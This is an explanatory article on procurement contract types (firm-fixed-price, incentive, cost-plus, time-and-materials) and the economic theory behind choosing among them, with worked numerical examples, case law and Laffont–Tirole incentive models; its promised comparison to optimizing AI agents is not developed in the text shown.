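# Fixed-Price and Cost-Reimbursement Contracts in Procurement, and What They Suggest about Optimizing AI Agents

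## How fixed-price and cost-reimbursement contracts work

A procurement contract sets out what a contractor will deliver and how the buyer will pay. Most payment arrangements are variations on two simple ones. Under a fixed-price contract, the parties agree in advance on a price that generally does not change with the contractor's costs. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, often called cost-plus, the buyer repays the contractor's allowable costs and adds a fee. The choice determines how much the contractor's profit depends on keeping costs down. Developers of AI agents face a related choice when they decide how hard to push a system toward a higher score.

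### Why some goods have no list price

People buy computers and washing machines at list price. New buildings, fighter jets and consulting services are not sold this way because the seller has to tailor them to one buyer (Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis, 2003, *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement*). By the time a washing machine is sold, its maker knows roughly what it cost to make. The contractor for a hospital wing or a custom payroll system promises to make it from a written description, and when the parties sign, neither knows what the work will cost.

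In construction, the buyer usually hires an architect first. The contractor then estimates its costs from the architect's drawings, the technical specifications and a report on the soil and rock under the site. Any of these can turn out to be wrong. So, unlike a price tag, the contract has to describe the work and set a rule for how the payment depends on what happens over the following months or years.

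### The main types

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for US federal purchasing, arranges contract types by how much responsibility the contractor carries for its own costs.

A firm-fixed-price contract, at one end of the range, pays the contractor the agreed price whatever it spends, so the contractor keeps or loses the difference. According to *Subpart 16.2* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, this contract puts the most risk on the contractor, gives it the strongest incentive to control costs, and creates the least administrative work for both sides. It suits purchases that the buyer can specify clearly and price fairly at the outset. Fixed-price contracts have been the default for US agencies since Executive Order 14402 of April 2026.

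Under a fixed-price incentive contract, the buyer and the contractor share overruns and savings. They negotiate a target cost, a target profit, a formula for adjusting the profit and a price ceiling. The contractor's profit rises above the target profit by its share of any saving on the target cost, and falls below it by its share of any overrun. Under Part 16 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the contractor absorbs any cost above the ceiling as a loss.

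The cost-plus-fixed-fee contract is at the far end of the range. The buyer repays allowable costs and adds a fee that the parties set at signing. The fee does not vary with actual cost, though the parties may adjust it if the work changes. According to *Subpart 16.3* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, this type makes it possible to contract for work that would otherwise be too risky for contractors, but it gives them only a minimum incentive to control costs. The contract includes an estimate of total cost, and a contractor that exceeds it without approval does so at its own risk.

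Under a time-and-materials contract, the buyer pays a fixed rate for each hour of labor, which covers wages, overhead and profit, and reimburses the actual cost of materials. Although the hourly rate is fixed, this is not a fixed-price contract. US agencies may use this type only when they cannot estimate the extent, duration or cost of the work with reasonable confidence. Because the hourly rate includes profit, the contractor can earn more when the job takes longer, up to a ceiling price that the contract must include.

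### One formula and a worked example

A single formula covers most of these arrangements:

payment = A + b × cost

Here A is a fixed sum and b is the share of cost that the buyer repays. The contractor bears the remaining share, s = 1 − b, so its profit is A − s × cost. Economists call s the power of the incentives. It equals 1 under a firm fixed price, where the contractor pays every extra dollar of cost, and 0 under cost plus a fixed fee. In his Nobel lecture, *Market Failures and Public Policy*, Tirole (2014) writes the contractor's net return as a − bC, where C is cost. His b is the power of the incentives, so it corresponds to s here.

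Suppose the parties expect a job to cost 100, and it ends up costing 80, 100 or 130. The incentive contract in the table has a target profit of 10, a contractor share of 40% and a price ceiling of 125.

| Contract | A | b | Power s | Final cost 80 | Final cost 100 | Final cost 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm-fixed-price, price 110 | 110 | 0 | 1 | Buyer pays 110; profit 30 | Buyer pays 110; profit 10 | Buyer pays 110; profit −20 |
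| Fixed-price incentive | 50 | 0.6 | 0.4 below the ceiling | Buyer pays 98; profit 18 | Buyer pays 110; profit 10 | Buyer pays 125; profit −5 |
| Cost-plus-fixed-fee, fee 8 | 8 | 1 | 0 | Buyer pays 88; profit 8 | Buyer pays 108; profit 8 | Buyer pays 138; profit 8 |

In the incentive row, the buyer pays 110 at the target cost of 100 and reimburses 60% of each dollar of cost, so A must be 50. At a final cost of 80, the contractor keeps 40% of the saving of 20, which raises its profit from 10 to 18. At 130, the formula alone would give a payment of 128 and a loss of 2, but the ceiling cuts the payment to 125 and increases the loss to 5. The ceiling starts to bind at a cost of 125. Past that point, the contractor bears every extra dollar, so the power rises from 0.4 to 1 and the contract becomes a fixed-price one.

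The rows show who bears the risk. When the cost rises from 100 to 130, the fixed-price contractor bears the whole overrun of 30. Under cost-plus the buyer bears it, if it approves the extra spending, and under the incentive contract each side bears 15. If the cost drops from 100 to 80, the fixed-price contractor keeps all 20 in savings, the incentive contractor keeps 8 and passes 12 on to the buyer, and the cost-plus contractor passes on all 20.

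The table holds the final cost the same for every contract, but in practice the contract influences the cost. A contractor that keeps the whole saving has much more reason to get the cost from 100 down to 80 than one that earns 8 either way. The buyer's payment of 88 in the left-hand column therefore doesn't show that cost-plus is the better deal for the buyer.

A cost-plus contractor has fewer ways to lose money, so the example gives it a fee of 8, while the other contractors expect a profit of 10. In a cost-plus-incentive-fee contract, the fee falls as costs rise, between a set maximum and minimum. Once the fee reaches its minimum, the contractor still receives that fee plus its costs, so the buyer bears any further overrun. In a fixed-price incentive contract, the buyer pays no more than a ceiling price, so the contractor bears any costs above it.

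### Why only some contracts need a cost audit

Whenever b is above zero, the buyer's payment depends on the cost that the contractor reports. A contractor that spent 100 might claim 120, perhaps by charging this job for hours that its staff worked on another. It would collect an extra 20 under the cost-plus contract in the table, an extra 12 under the incentive contract, and nothing extra under the firm fixed price, where the payment does not depend on cost.

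The standard US audit clause follows this logic. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.215-2 Audit and Records-Negotiation* (2020) gives the government the right to examine cost records and inspect the contractor's plants under cost-reimbursement, incentive, time-and-materials, labor-hour and price-redeterminable contracts. Firm-fixed-price contracts are not on that list, but if the contractor had to submit certified cost or pricing data during negotiations, the government may still check whether those data were accurate, complete and current. This audit examines how the parties arrived at the price, and the contractor remains free to spend less than it predicted.

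A low-powered contract reduces the contractor's risk, but the buyer has to supervise the work as well as audit the costs. Before a US agency can sign a cost-reimbursement contract, the contractor must have an accounting system that can separate the costs of this job from those of its other work, and the agency must have enough staff to manage the contract, including a designated representative to monitor performance and cost controls. For time-and-materials work, the Federal Acquisition Regulation requires "appropriate Government surveillance" because the contractor has no positive profit incentive to use labor efficiently.

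### The ban on percentage-of-cost fees

US law forbids cost-plus contracts in which the fee is a percentage of actual cost. If the fee in the example were 8% of actual cost instead of a flat 8, the contractor would earn 6.4 on a job that cost 80, 8 on one that cost 100 and 10.4 on one that cost 130. This would give the contractor a reason to spend more, whereas a fixed fee only removes most of the reason to spend less. In the formula, b would be 1.08 and the power would be −0.08.

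In *Muschany v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court found that Congress had imposed the ban to avoid abuses that were common before and during the First World War, when the government guaranteed contractors their costs plus a profit. A contractor with a binding contract on those terms could "pay liberally for reimbursable items because higher costs meant a higher fee". *War Economy*, a history of New Zealand's economy in the Second World War, blames the same kind of contract for encouraging inefficiency and "spinning out the job".

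Congress deliberately left the fixed fee legal. According to the Court, legislators hoped that removing the risk of loss would bring quick work and lower total spending at a time of rising wages and prices, since contractors who carried that risk would have charged for it. The fee must be a definite sum when the government becomes bound to pay it. A bidder may privately work out its price by adding a percentage to its expected costs, as long as the resulting bid is fixed. In *Muschany*, an agent earned 5% of the price of land that the government bought for a munitions plant. The Court allowed the commission, though it may have been unwise, because the government knew the exact amount when it accepted each offer.

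U.S. law still uses percentages to limit fixed fees. For defense research and development, the U.S. Code caps the fee at 15% of the estimated cost. The general cap for civilian agencies' contracts is 10%. Both caps are based on the estimated cost, so an overrun does not raise the fee.

Contractors cannot get around the ban with a sliding scale. Under one Army contract for computer time, a broker's fee was 13.5% of invoices below $25,000. The rate fell in steps to 6% for invoices of $75,000 or more, and the fee dropped at each step. An invoice just under $25,000 earned about $3,375, while one of exactly $25,000 earned $2,750. But the fee then rose with the size of the invoice, and was back to about $3,375 at $30,700. In *Marketing Consultants International Limited* (1975), the Comptroller General ruled that the broker still had an incentive to raise costs far enough to make up for each drop.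 The decision applied four tests for a banned fee: the percentage rate is set in advance, it applies to actual costs, the total is uncertain at signing, and the total rises with costs. Where the Army first chose a supplier's fixed-price offer, the same percentage was lawful because the fee was then a known sum.

### What the buyer cannot see

If a buyer could observe everything, it could order the contractor to work efficiently and then reimburse the cost. Two gaps in the buyer's knowledge prevent this.

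Moral hazard is the problem that the buyer cannot see how hard the contractor works to hold costs down. Finding cheaper suppliers or reorganizing a badly run site takes effort, and the contractor weighs that effort against the share of the savings it keeps. With a power of 0.4, it keeps 40 cents of each dollar saved, so it has no financial reason to save a dollar if doing so takes effort it values at 50 cents, even though the two sides together would be better off.

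Adverse selection arises before signing, because the contractor knows whether the job is cheap or expensive for it to do and the buyer does not. The contractor may have suitable equipment standing idle, for example, or have built something similar before. *Jean Tirole* (2014), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for the prize, sets out a model with both problems, in which cost equals a starting level that only the contractor knows minus the savings from effort that only the contractor observes. A buyer who sees a final cost of 100 can't tell whether the contractor saved 20 on a 120 job or 5 on a 105 job.

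Together these gaps produce information rent. This is profit above the minimum the contractor needs to take the job, and it arises because the buyer does not know the contractor's true costs. Suppose the job costs some contractors 80 and others 100, each needs a profit of 10, and the buyer cannot tell them apart. To be certain of attracting a contractor, the buyer has to offer a fixed price of 110. A low-cost contractor that accepts makes a profit of 30, of which 20 is rent. If the same contractor had instead cut its costs from 100 to 80 through hard work, part of the 30 would be payment for that work. Tirole stresses that the buyer cannot separate the rent from the payment for work, and that taking back the profit afterward destroys the incentive that produced the savings.

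In shipbuilding contracts from the First World War, the U.S. government's Fleet Corporation agreed to pay Bethlehem's shipyards their actual costs, a fixed profit, and half of any amount by which costs came in below an agreed estimate. A lower court in *United States v. Bethlehem Steel Corporation* put the base cost of the ships at about $93 million and the savings bonus at more than $13 million, on top of fixed profits of nearly $12 million. Since the bonus was half the savings, the estimate must have been at least about $119 million. The government paid about $8 million of the bonus and refused the rest. When the dispute reached the U.S. Supreme Court in 1942, the Court declined to read into the contracts any duty to make special efforts to save. It is hard to tell from these figures how much of the gap between estimate and cost came from good management and how much from a generous estimate.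 To the extent that Bethlehem knew the estimate was generous and the government did not, the bonus was information rent.

### When the work changes

In customized projects, the work itself often changes after the contract is signed. In construction, according to Bajari and colleagues, the usual causes are defective plans, changes in what the buyer wants, and site conditions that differ from the initial reports. The parties then negotiate a change order, a written amendment that describes the altered work and usually adjusts the price and completion date. If they cannot agree, many building contracts let the architect order the change anyway and base the payment on reasonable costs. This tends to create extra paperwork and damage the working relationship.

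A fixed price covers only the work in the contract, and the contractor will not do more without more pay. The −20 in the table therefore holds only if the contractor has to bear the extra 30. If the extra cost came from the contractor's own poor workmanship, it is an overrun and the contractor bears it. If it came from rock that the site report had missed, the contractor may be entitled to a change order, and the buyer could end up paying most of it. Both sides have 30 at stake in any dispute over the cause. Under cost-plus, the buyer repays the allowable cost in either case, so they can argue only over the fee. Such changes come up more often in complex projects, which is why complexity matters so much in choosing between the two types.

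## Theory of hidden costs and contractor profits

Suppose for now that the work goes as planned, with no change orders. Because the contractor's costs and effort are hidden, the buyer still faces a tradeoff between high power, which lowers costs, and low power, which limits the contractor's profit. Laffont and Tirole worked out the best compromise in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (1986).

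Laffont and Tirole's model built on two models from 1982. David Baron and Roger Myerson had studied a regulator who could not see a firm's costs, but the firm in their model could not lower them. David Sappington added hidden cost-cutting effort but considered only linear contracts, those of the form A + b × cost. Laffont and Tirole let the buyer use any payment rule.

### The Laffont–Tirole model

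The contractor's final cost is its type minus its effort:

C = β − e

The type β is what the job would cost if the contractor made no effort to save. The effort e is the amount the contractor cuts from β. Effort is unpleasant or expensive for the contractor, and ψ(e) is the monetary value of that burden. This value rises at an increasing rate because the contractor makes the easiest savings first. From society's point of view, the contractor should keep cutting until the last dollar saved takes a dollar's worth of effort.

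The buyer observes only the final cost C, but knows the range of possible types, how likely each is, and how costly effort is. Both sides care only about average outcomes, so risk does not matter yet.

Any offer the buyer makes has to satisfy three constraints. The participation constraint requires that every type at least break even after counting its effort, or it will reject the offer. The effort constraint reflects moral hazard, since the buyer gets only the effort that the payment rule makes worthwhile. If the buyer offers different contracts to different types, the self-selection constraint requires that each type prefer the one meant for it. This last constraint makes the problem hard, because a low-cost contractor can always pretend to be a high-cost one and put in less effort.

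The buyer in the model is a government, which wants to limit rent because it pays with taxes, and taxes discourage productive activity. Raising a dollar therefore costs society 1 + λ dollars. *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation* (Armstrong and Sappington, 2005) cites an estimate for λ of about 0.3 in developed countries and well above 1 in poorer ones. Other models ignore the cost of taxation and assume that the government values a dollar of contractor profit less than a dollar in citizens' hands. The two approaches give similar results.

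Laffont and Tirole proved that a menu of linear contracts is optimal for the buyer. The contractor announces what it expects the job to cost, and the announcement determines a lump sum and the share of any overrun that the buyer will repay. A contractor that announces the lowest possible cost gets a fixed price. Contractors that announce higher costs get some reimbursement, which weakens their incentive to keep costs down.

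### A worked example

As a simple example, suppose there are two equally likely types of contractor. Without any effort to reduce costs, one type would complete the project for 100 and the other for 104. Reducing the cost by e requires effort that costs the contractor e²/20. The buyer wants to pay as little as possible on average, and the contractor will accept any contract that covers its cost and effort.

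Under a contract with power s, the contractor keeps s of each dollar it saves. Once it has cut its cost by e, saving another dollar takes effort worth e/10, so it stops at e = 10s. Under a fixed price (s = 1), it cuts its cost by 10 with effort worth 5, for a net saving of 5, while under cost-plus (s = 0) it cuts nothing.

If the buyer could see the contractor's type, it would offer the low-cost contractor a fixed price of 95 and the high-cost contractor 99, and pay 97 on average. But the buyer can't see the type, so the low-cost contractor would claim to be high-cost and collect 99.

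The buyer can reimburse both types of contractor under a cost-plus contract. Neither type then earns any rent, but neither makes an effort, and the buyer pays 102 on average. Alternatively, the buyer can offer a single fixed price of 99, the lowest that both types will accept. Both then work efficiently, and the buyer saves 3 on average, even though the low-cost contractor earns a rent of 4.

A menu does better than either. The buyer offers a choice between a fixed price of 97.4 and an incentive contract that pays 60.6 plus 40% of cost. The high-cost contractor picks the incentive contract because it would lose 1.6 at the fixed price. The incentive contract has a power of 0.6, so the contractor cuts its cost by 6, to 98, at an effort cost of 1.8. The buyer pays 60.6 + 39.2 = 99.8, which exactly covers the contractor's cost and effort.

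The low-cost contractor earns a rent of 2.4 under the fixed price, since its cost and effort total 95. Under the incentive contract, it would cut its cost to 94 and receive 98.2, which after 1.8 of effort also leaves 2.4. It therefore gains nothing by pretending to have high costs, and a slightly higher fixed price would make it strictly prefer the fixed-price contract.

| Offer | Payment to low-cost contractor | Its rent | Payment to high-cost contractor | Average payment |
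|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-plus for both | 100 | 0 | 104 | 102 |
| One fixed price | 99 | 4 | 99 | 99 |
| One incentive contract, power 0.8 | 98.4 | 3.2 | 99.2 | 98.8 |
| Menu: fixed price, or power 0.6 | 97.4 | 2.4 | 99.8 | 98.6 |
| Buyer knows the type | 95 | 0 | 99 | 97 |

The menu is less efficient than the single fixed price, but it reduces the rent. The high-cost contractor saves 6 instead of 10, which raises the total of its cost and effort by 0.8, while the low-cost contractor's rent falls by 1.6. The two types are equally likely, so the buyer gains 0.4 on average.

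An auditor who looked only at the high-cost contractor would find that it spent 98 on a job it could have done for 94. The buyer accepts this waste on purpose. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out that unnecessarily high costs do not prove that a contract is badly designed.

### Where the 0.6 comes from

Let s be the power of the contract meant for the high-cost contractor. That contractor's final cost is 104 − 10s and its effort costs it 5s², so the buyer must pay it

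104 − 10s + 5s²

If the low-cost contractor took this contract, it would make the same effort but start from a cost that is 4 lower. It bears a share s of its costs, so it would keep 4s of the advantage. To stop it from pretending, the buyer has to offer at least that much rent in the fixed price, which becomes 95 + 4s. With the two types equally likely, the average payment is

½(95 + 4s) + ½(104 − 10s + 5s²) = 99.5 − 3s + 2.5s²

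This is lowest at s = 0.6, where its slope, −3 + 5s, is zero. Raising the power slightly above 0.6 would still draw more useful effort from the high-cost contractor, but the buyer would pay more in extra rent to the low-cost contractor than it would gain from that effort.

The low-cost contractor gets a fixed price because lowering the power of its contract would weaken its effort to cut costs without reducing its rent. That rent depends on how attractive it finds the high-cost contractor's contract, not on the power of its own. The high-cost contractor has no wish to imitate the low-cost one, so the buyer doesn't need to deter it by lowering that power.

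If the gap between the two costs is D instead of 4, the same steps give s = 1 − D/10. Doubling the gap to 8 lowers the best power to 0.2. The high-cost contractor then cuts its cost by only 2, and the low-cost contractor's rent is 1.6, compared with 8 under a single fixed price. Once the gap reaches 10, the best contract for the high-cost contractor is cost-plus. Hidden differences in cost therefore justify weaker incentives, even when effort is just as productive as before.

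The best power also depends on the probability that the contractor is low-cost. With a gap of 4, the best power rises to about 0.87 if that probability is one in four, because the buyer rarely pays the rent. It falls to zero if the probability is three in four.

The case for low power also depends largely on how much the buyer minds the contractor's profit. The buyer in the example treats every dollar of rent as a loss. A government that counts the contractor's profit as part of national welfare, and objects only to the cost of raising taxes, would choose a power of about 0.91 if λ is 0.3.

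### From two types to many

In the full model, β can take any value in a range. Each type can imitate the type with the next higher cost, so the rents accumulate. A contractor whose untouched cost is a dollar lower than the next type's must receive s dollars more in rent, where s is the power of the contract at that point in the range. Only the highest-cost type earns no rent. Caillaud, Guesnerie and colleagues (1987), in *Government Intervention in Production and Incentives Theory*, call a firm that earns these rents an "informational monopoly", because its profit comes from what it knows.

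Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, restate the solution for a single contract. In terms of power, it is

s(β) = 1 − [λ/(1 + λ)] × [F(β)/f(β)] × ψ″(e)

F(β) is the probability that the contractor's type is β or lower, and f(β) is how densely types cluster at β. The ratio compares the contractors who would collect extra rent if the buyer raised the power at β with those who would work harder. The last term, ψ″, measures how quickly effort gets harder. At the bottom of the range F is zero, so the power is 1. Economists call this "no distortion at the top", where the top means the most efficient type. Similarly, in James Mirrlees's theory of income tax, the highest earner should face a marginal tax rate of zero.

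If untouched costs are spread evenly from 100 to 104 and the buyer again aims only to minimize its payments, the formula gives a power of 1 for an untouched cost of 100, 0.8 for 102 and 0.6 for 104.

With many types of contractor, the buyer loses nothing by using linear contracts. With only two, it could pay slightly less than 98.6 on average by offering a contract that pays 99.8 if the final cost is exactly 98 and nothing otherwise. A low-cost contractor that took this contract would have to stop cutting costs at 98 and would gain only 1.6, so the buyer could lower the fixed price to 96.6 and pay 98.2 on average. But a contractor that finished below 98 would be paid nothing, and the contract would fail as soon as weather or luck affected the cost. Linear contracts still work under such shocks, because the shocks don't change the choices of a contractor that cares only about averages.

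### How much a simple menu achieves

A menu with a separate contract for every type would be hard to write and even harder to explain. *Simple menus of contracts in cost-based procurement and regulation* (Rogerson, 2003) reduces the menu to two options, a fixed price or full cost reimbursement. If untouched costs are evenly distributed and the cost of effort is quadratic, as in e²/20, this simple menu captures at least three quarters of what the optimal menu achieves.

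In *Simple Cost Sharing Contracts*, Chu and Sappington define Rogerson's three-quarters figure as the saving from his menu divided by the saving from the optimal menu. Each saving is the reduction in the buyer's expected payment compared with reimbursing costs for everyone. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes the figure more broadly, as a share of the social surplus from the optimal menu, which could suggest that a quarter of the project's value is at stake.

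The difference is large. Keep the same effort cost, but spread the untouched costs evenly from 100 to 110:

| Offer | Average payment | Saving against cost reimbursement | Share of the possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost reimbursement for all | 105.00 | 0 | 0% |
| One fixed price that all accept | 105.00 | 0 | 0% |
| Choice of fixed price or reimbursement | 103.75 | 1.25 | 75% |
| Choice of power ⅔ or reimbursement | 103.52 | 1.48 | 89% |
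| Optimal menu | 103.33 | 1.67 | 100% |

The simple menu offers a fixed price of 100, which contractors with untouched costs below 105 accept. It captures three quarters of the possible saving, and the quarter it misses is only 0.42 on a job that costs the buyer more than 103. It captures a larger share when the range of costs is narrower. With costs from 100 to 104, the share is about 92%, and every contractor takes the fixed price.

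The guarantee depends on costs being evenly spread. Chu and Sappington also studied cases in which high costs are more likely than low ones. In one case, the range of untouched costs is ten times the largest net saving that effort can achieve, and only one contractor in 16 falls in the cheaper half of the range. The simple menu then secures less than 20% of the possible saving, because almost no contractor accepts a fixed price low enough to be worth offering, and a higher price leaves contractors with large rents. Replacing the fixed price with a cost-sharing contract raises that figure to more than 80%. Across the family of distributions they studied, a choice between cost sharing and reimbursement always secured more than 73% of the possible saving.

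Sometimes a single contract serves the buyer almost as well as a menu. In the two-type example, the best single incentive contract costs 98.8 on average, only 0.2 more than the menu. *Employing Simple Cost-Sharing Policies to Motivate the Efficient Implementation of Distributed Energy Resources* (Brown and Sappington, 2018) likewise found that giving an electricity utility a choice among cost-sharing policies typically gains very little. Choosing the wrong power is more expensive than forgoing the menu. In the example, a single contract with a power of 0.2 instead of 0.8 would cost the buyer 100.6. *Optimal Procurement of Distributed Energy Resources* (Brown and Sappington, 2017) warned that failing to fit the degree of cost sharing to the circumstances can raise procurement costs substantially.

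### What the buyer has to know

A common objection is that no real buyer has the information needed to design the optimal menu. The theory assumes that the buyer does not know the contractor's type but does know the exact probability of each type and the cost of effort. Armstrong and Sappington acknowledge that this branch of theory assumes a regulator who knows the precise limits of its own knowledge.

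If the buyer offers the two-type menu believing that the high cost is 104 when it is really 108, the high-cost contractor would lose 2.4 even on the incentive contract. It therefore turns down both contracts, leaving the buyer without a contractor half the time. The buyer also needs to know about the contractor's outside opportunities. *Menus of Linear Contracts in Procurement with Type-Dependent Reservation Utility* (Evans, 2010) examines contractors whose outside opportunities depend on their type, and finds that this creates an incentive that works against the usual one to exaggerate costs.

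Buyers can narrow the range of plausible costs with expert estimates, as Farid Gasmi, Laffont and William Sharkey did for telephone networks using engineering models. In the two-type example, perfect knowledge of the contractor's cost would be worth 1.6 per job (98.6 minus 97), so a perfectly reliable expert who charged less than that would be worth hiring, though real experts are less reliable. Zimper and Molefinyane (2021), in *When is Knowledge Acquisition Socially Beneficial in the Laffont–Tirole Regulatory Framework?*, add that a government has to pay for the expert out of taxes too. When taxes do more damage, the information becomes more valuable but also more expensive.

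Simple menus need less information, and a reimbursement option protects the buyer from ending up with no contractor. Garrett (2014), in *Robustness of simple menus of contracts in cost-based procurement*, considered a buyer who does not know the contractor's preferences about effort and wants to limit what it pays in the worst case. Offering a choice between a fixed price and reimbursement achieves this. Other schemes sometimes do too, but none is cheaper for some contractor preferences without being more expensive for others.

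Some US regulators have offered firms roughly this choice, and UK regulators have used menus based on a version of the model, according to the consultancy Oxera. Negotiation may have a similar effect without a formal menu, since a firm that expects low costs will push for a fixed price and one that expects high costs will resist it. The theory is probably most useful for this kind of qualitative guidance, because a procurement office is unlikely to be able to calculate an exact power such as 0.6.

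### Bidding, risk and competition

So far the buyer has faced a single contractor. In *Bidding for Contracts*, McAfee and McMillan (1986) modeled several firms that submit sealed bids and may be risk-averse. They looked for the best linear contract to offer the winner, weighing the incentive to limit costs against stronger bidding competition and the sharing of risk. They concluded that the best contract is never cost-plus and is usually an incentive contract, though it may be fixed-price.

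To see why cost-plus loses, suppose two firms bid, each with an untouched cost of 100 or 104 with equal probability. If the buyer will repay all costs, it cannot tell from the bids which firm is cheaper, and the winner's untouched cost averages 102. If the winner must bear even a tiny share of its costs, a low-cost firm can afford to bid less than a high-cost one. The buyer then gets a high-cost firm only when both are high-cost, one time in four, so the average falls to 101, and the tiny share creates only a tiny rent. A buyer with a single contractor has no choice of firm to improve, which is why cost-plus could still be the best choice for a high-cost contractor in the earlier example.

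Risk aversion, by contrast, favors sharing the cost risk. Under a fixed price, a contractor that dislikes risk adds a premium to its bid. Suppose the buyer knows the contractor's type, but the contractor would need an extra 5 to carry the whole cost risk, and this premium grows with the square of the share it bears. The best power is then 0.5 instead of 1. *Essays on Asymmetric Information in Government Contracting* (West, 1992) describes a similar result from Martin Weitzman, in which the buyer should bear a larger share when the contractor is more averse to risk or the cost is more uncertain.

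Competition raises the best power for a contract because it helps limit the contractor's rent. In *Auctioning Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1985), firms announce their expected costs, and the winner receives a linear contract, with higher power if it announced a lower cost. The winner's fixed payment also depends on the second-lowest announcement, so a close rival reduces the winner's profit.

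In the two-type example, a second bidder halves the chance that the buyer has to use the high-cost contract and, in the best auction, also halves the expected rent. Both sides of the tradeoff shrink equally, so the power of the high-cost contract stays at 0.6. But the winner is now low-cost three times out of four and so usually gets a fixed price, which raises the average power from 0.8 to 0.9. The buyer's average payment drops from 98.6 to 96.8.

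Comparing the contractor with similar firms can also raise the power. If a comparison narrows the plausible cost gap D from 4 to 2, s = 1 − D/10 rises from 0.6 to 0.8. Consistent with this, West predicts more cost sharing when there are fewer bidders or when their expected costs are more spread out.

Competition has a drawback because a firm can bid low to win the contract and then cut back on effort. *Competitive Procurement With Ex Post Moral Hazard* shows that a buyer may therefore want to limit competition, or sometimes choose a less efficient firm. The danger is greatest when effort affects quality that the contract does not measure.

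### Fixed prices when the buyer cannot see the final cost

Cost sharing is possible only if the buyer can observe the final cost. *Pairing provision price and default remedy* (Liu and Lu, 2018) studies a purchase in which the buyer cannot. The contractor first does research to find a cheaper way of making the product, then learns its production cost. Its research ability, research effort, and production cost are all hidden from the buyer. If the contractor fails to deliver, the buyer can get the product elsewhere at a known price.

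The best arrangement in this model is a menu of fixed-price contracts, each with a penalty for not delivering, in which a higher price comes with a higher penalty. Suppose one contract pays 100 with a penalty of 15, another pays 90 with a penalty of 2, and the outside price is 120. A firm that is confident of finding a cheap method prefers the first, because it expects to deliver and collect the higher price. A firm that expects to fail takes the second, because it cares more about the penalty.

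Once the contractor knows its cost, it delivers if it would lose less by delivering than by paying the penalty. It will deliver at any cost up to 115 under the first contract and up to 92 under the second. Liu and Lu found that the price plus the penalty should never exceed the outside price, so the contractor never has a reason to deliver at a cost above what the buyer would pay elsewhere.

This gives fixed prices a justification besides their simplicity, but it doesn't overturn Laffont and Tirole's case for cost sharing, because the buyer in Liu and Lu's setting has no reliable cost figure on which to base the sharing. The result applies best to purchases where the buyer cannot audit the contractor's costs, or where an audit would cost more than it saves.

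### When the same parties meet again

All these menus work by getting the contractor to reveal its type, which is safe for the contractor only if the buyer will not later use that information against it. Laffont and Tirole's 1988 paper examines a buyer who hires the same firm twice and cannot commit to the second contract when signing the first.

In the two-type example, a low-cost contractor earns 2.4 on the first job whether it accepts the fixed price of 97.4 or the incentive contract. Accepting the fixed price reveals that its costs are low, so the buyer will offer only 95 for the second job. If it takes the incentive contract instead, the buyer will mistake it for a high-cost firm and offer 99, which leaves it another 4. To get an honest choice, the buyer would have to raise the first fixed price to 101.4, but then even a high-cost contractor would accept, make 2.4, and decline the second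 job.

Under the ratchet effect, good performance today leads to tougher terms tomorrow, so the contractor hides how efficient it is. Laffont and Tirole mention garment workers at Levi's who hid finished stock so as not to look too productive. They proved that when contractors' efficiency varies continuously, no first contract can get every type of contractor to reveal its efficiency. A buyer that could commit to future terms would offer the same menu of contracts both times and ignore what it had learned. Without that commitment, the contractor has reason to doubt that it will keep the savings, so a high-powered contract gives it less reason to cut costs than the terms suggest.

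## Theory of complexity and costly renegotiation

In the models so far, both sides know exactly what the contractor will build, and only the cost is in doubt. Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, instead assume that when the parties sign, the contractor knows no more about its costs than the buyer does, but the plans may turn out to be wrong. The buyer therefore has to decide how much to spend on planning as well as how to pay the contractor.

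Plans can fail even when the danger is familiar. The Getty Museum was under construction when the Northridge earthquake struck Los Angeles, and the builders learned from it that the structure needed substantial changes. Everyone knew that Los Angeles has earthquakes, but according to *Contracting in the Shadow of the Law* (Chakravarty and MacLeod, 2008), it is expensive to learn in advance exactly what one would do.

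### Completeness, complexity and the cost of design

Bajari and colleagues give a short version of the model. Design completeness, τ, is the share of the necessary instructions that the buyer writes down before signing. It equals the probability that the plans cover what actually happens. With probability 1 − τ, something happens that the plans don't cover, and the project needs a change.

Complexity, T, can be thought of as the number of instructions in a full description of the project. The cost of design, d(τ, T), rises with completeness and with complexity. An extra step toward completeness also costs more on a complex project than on a simple one. The buyer's expected gain is

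τ × v + (1 − τ) × v′ − c − d(τ, T)

where v is the value of the project if the plans hold, v′ is its value if they fail, and c is the cost of the work. A fixed price makes c lower, but it also makes v′ lower, because changes cause more trouble.

### Why bargaining over changes wastes value

When the parties negotiate a change to a fixed-price contract, the contractor knows what the change would cost it and the buyer does not. This is the same hidden-cost problem, but it arises after signing, when the buyer can no longer easily switch to another firm.

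Suppose a change is worth 30 to the buyer and costs the contractor either 10 or 25, with equal probability, so it is worth making in both cases. If the buyer offers 25, the contractor always accepts and the buyer gains 5. If the buyer offers 10, the contractor accepts only when its cost is 10, so the buyer gains 20 half the time, or 10 on average. A buyer who can make only one offer therefore offers 10, and half the time a worthwhile change does not happen. Under cost-plus, the buyer orders the change, repays whatever it costs, and gains 12.5 on average.

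Failed bargains are only part of the adaptation cost, which is everything lost when a contract changes, beyond the cost of the extra work. Herweg and Schmidt (2017), in *Auctions versus Negotiations*, divide this cost into direct and indirect kinds. Direct costs arise when a new design disrupts the timetable and the contracts with subcontractors, suppliers and customers. An airport that opens late, as Berlin's did, has to rearrange its agreements with airlines, hotels, shops and bus companies. Indirect costs come from disputes, in which each side blames the other for the change and experiences its own concessions as losses. A contractor that won with a very low bid may also see the change as a chance to raise its price.

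Cost-plus contracts avoid much of the dispute over the price of changes, but little of the disruption the changes cause. The model depends only on the difference in the cost of changes between fixed-price and cost-plus contracts, so it still works if changes are expensive under both.

### A worked example

Suppose a project is worth 150 to the buyer. It costs 100 under a fixed-price contract and 110 under cost-plus. An unplanned change destroys 40 of that value under the fixed-price contract and none under cost-plus.

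If the plans already exist, a fixed price saves the buyer 10 for certain but loses 40 if a change is needed, so it is better when the chance of a change is below 25%.

Now let the buyer choose how complete to make the plans, at a cost of Tτ²/2. Under cost-plus, planning has no benefit in this example, so the buyer does none and gains 150 − 110 = 40. Under a fixed price, the buyer gains

50 − 40(1 − τ) − Tτ²/2

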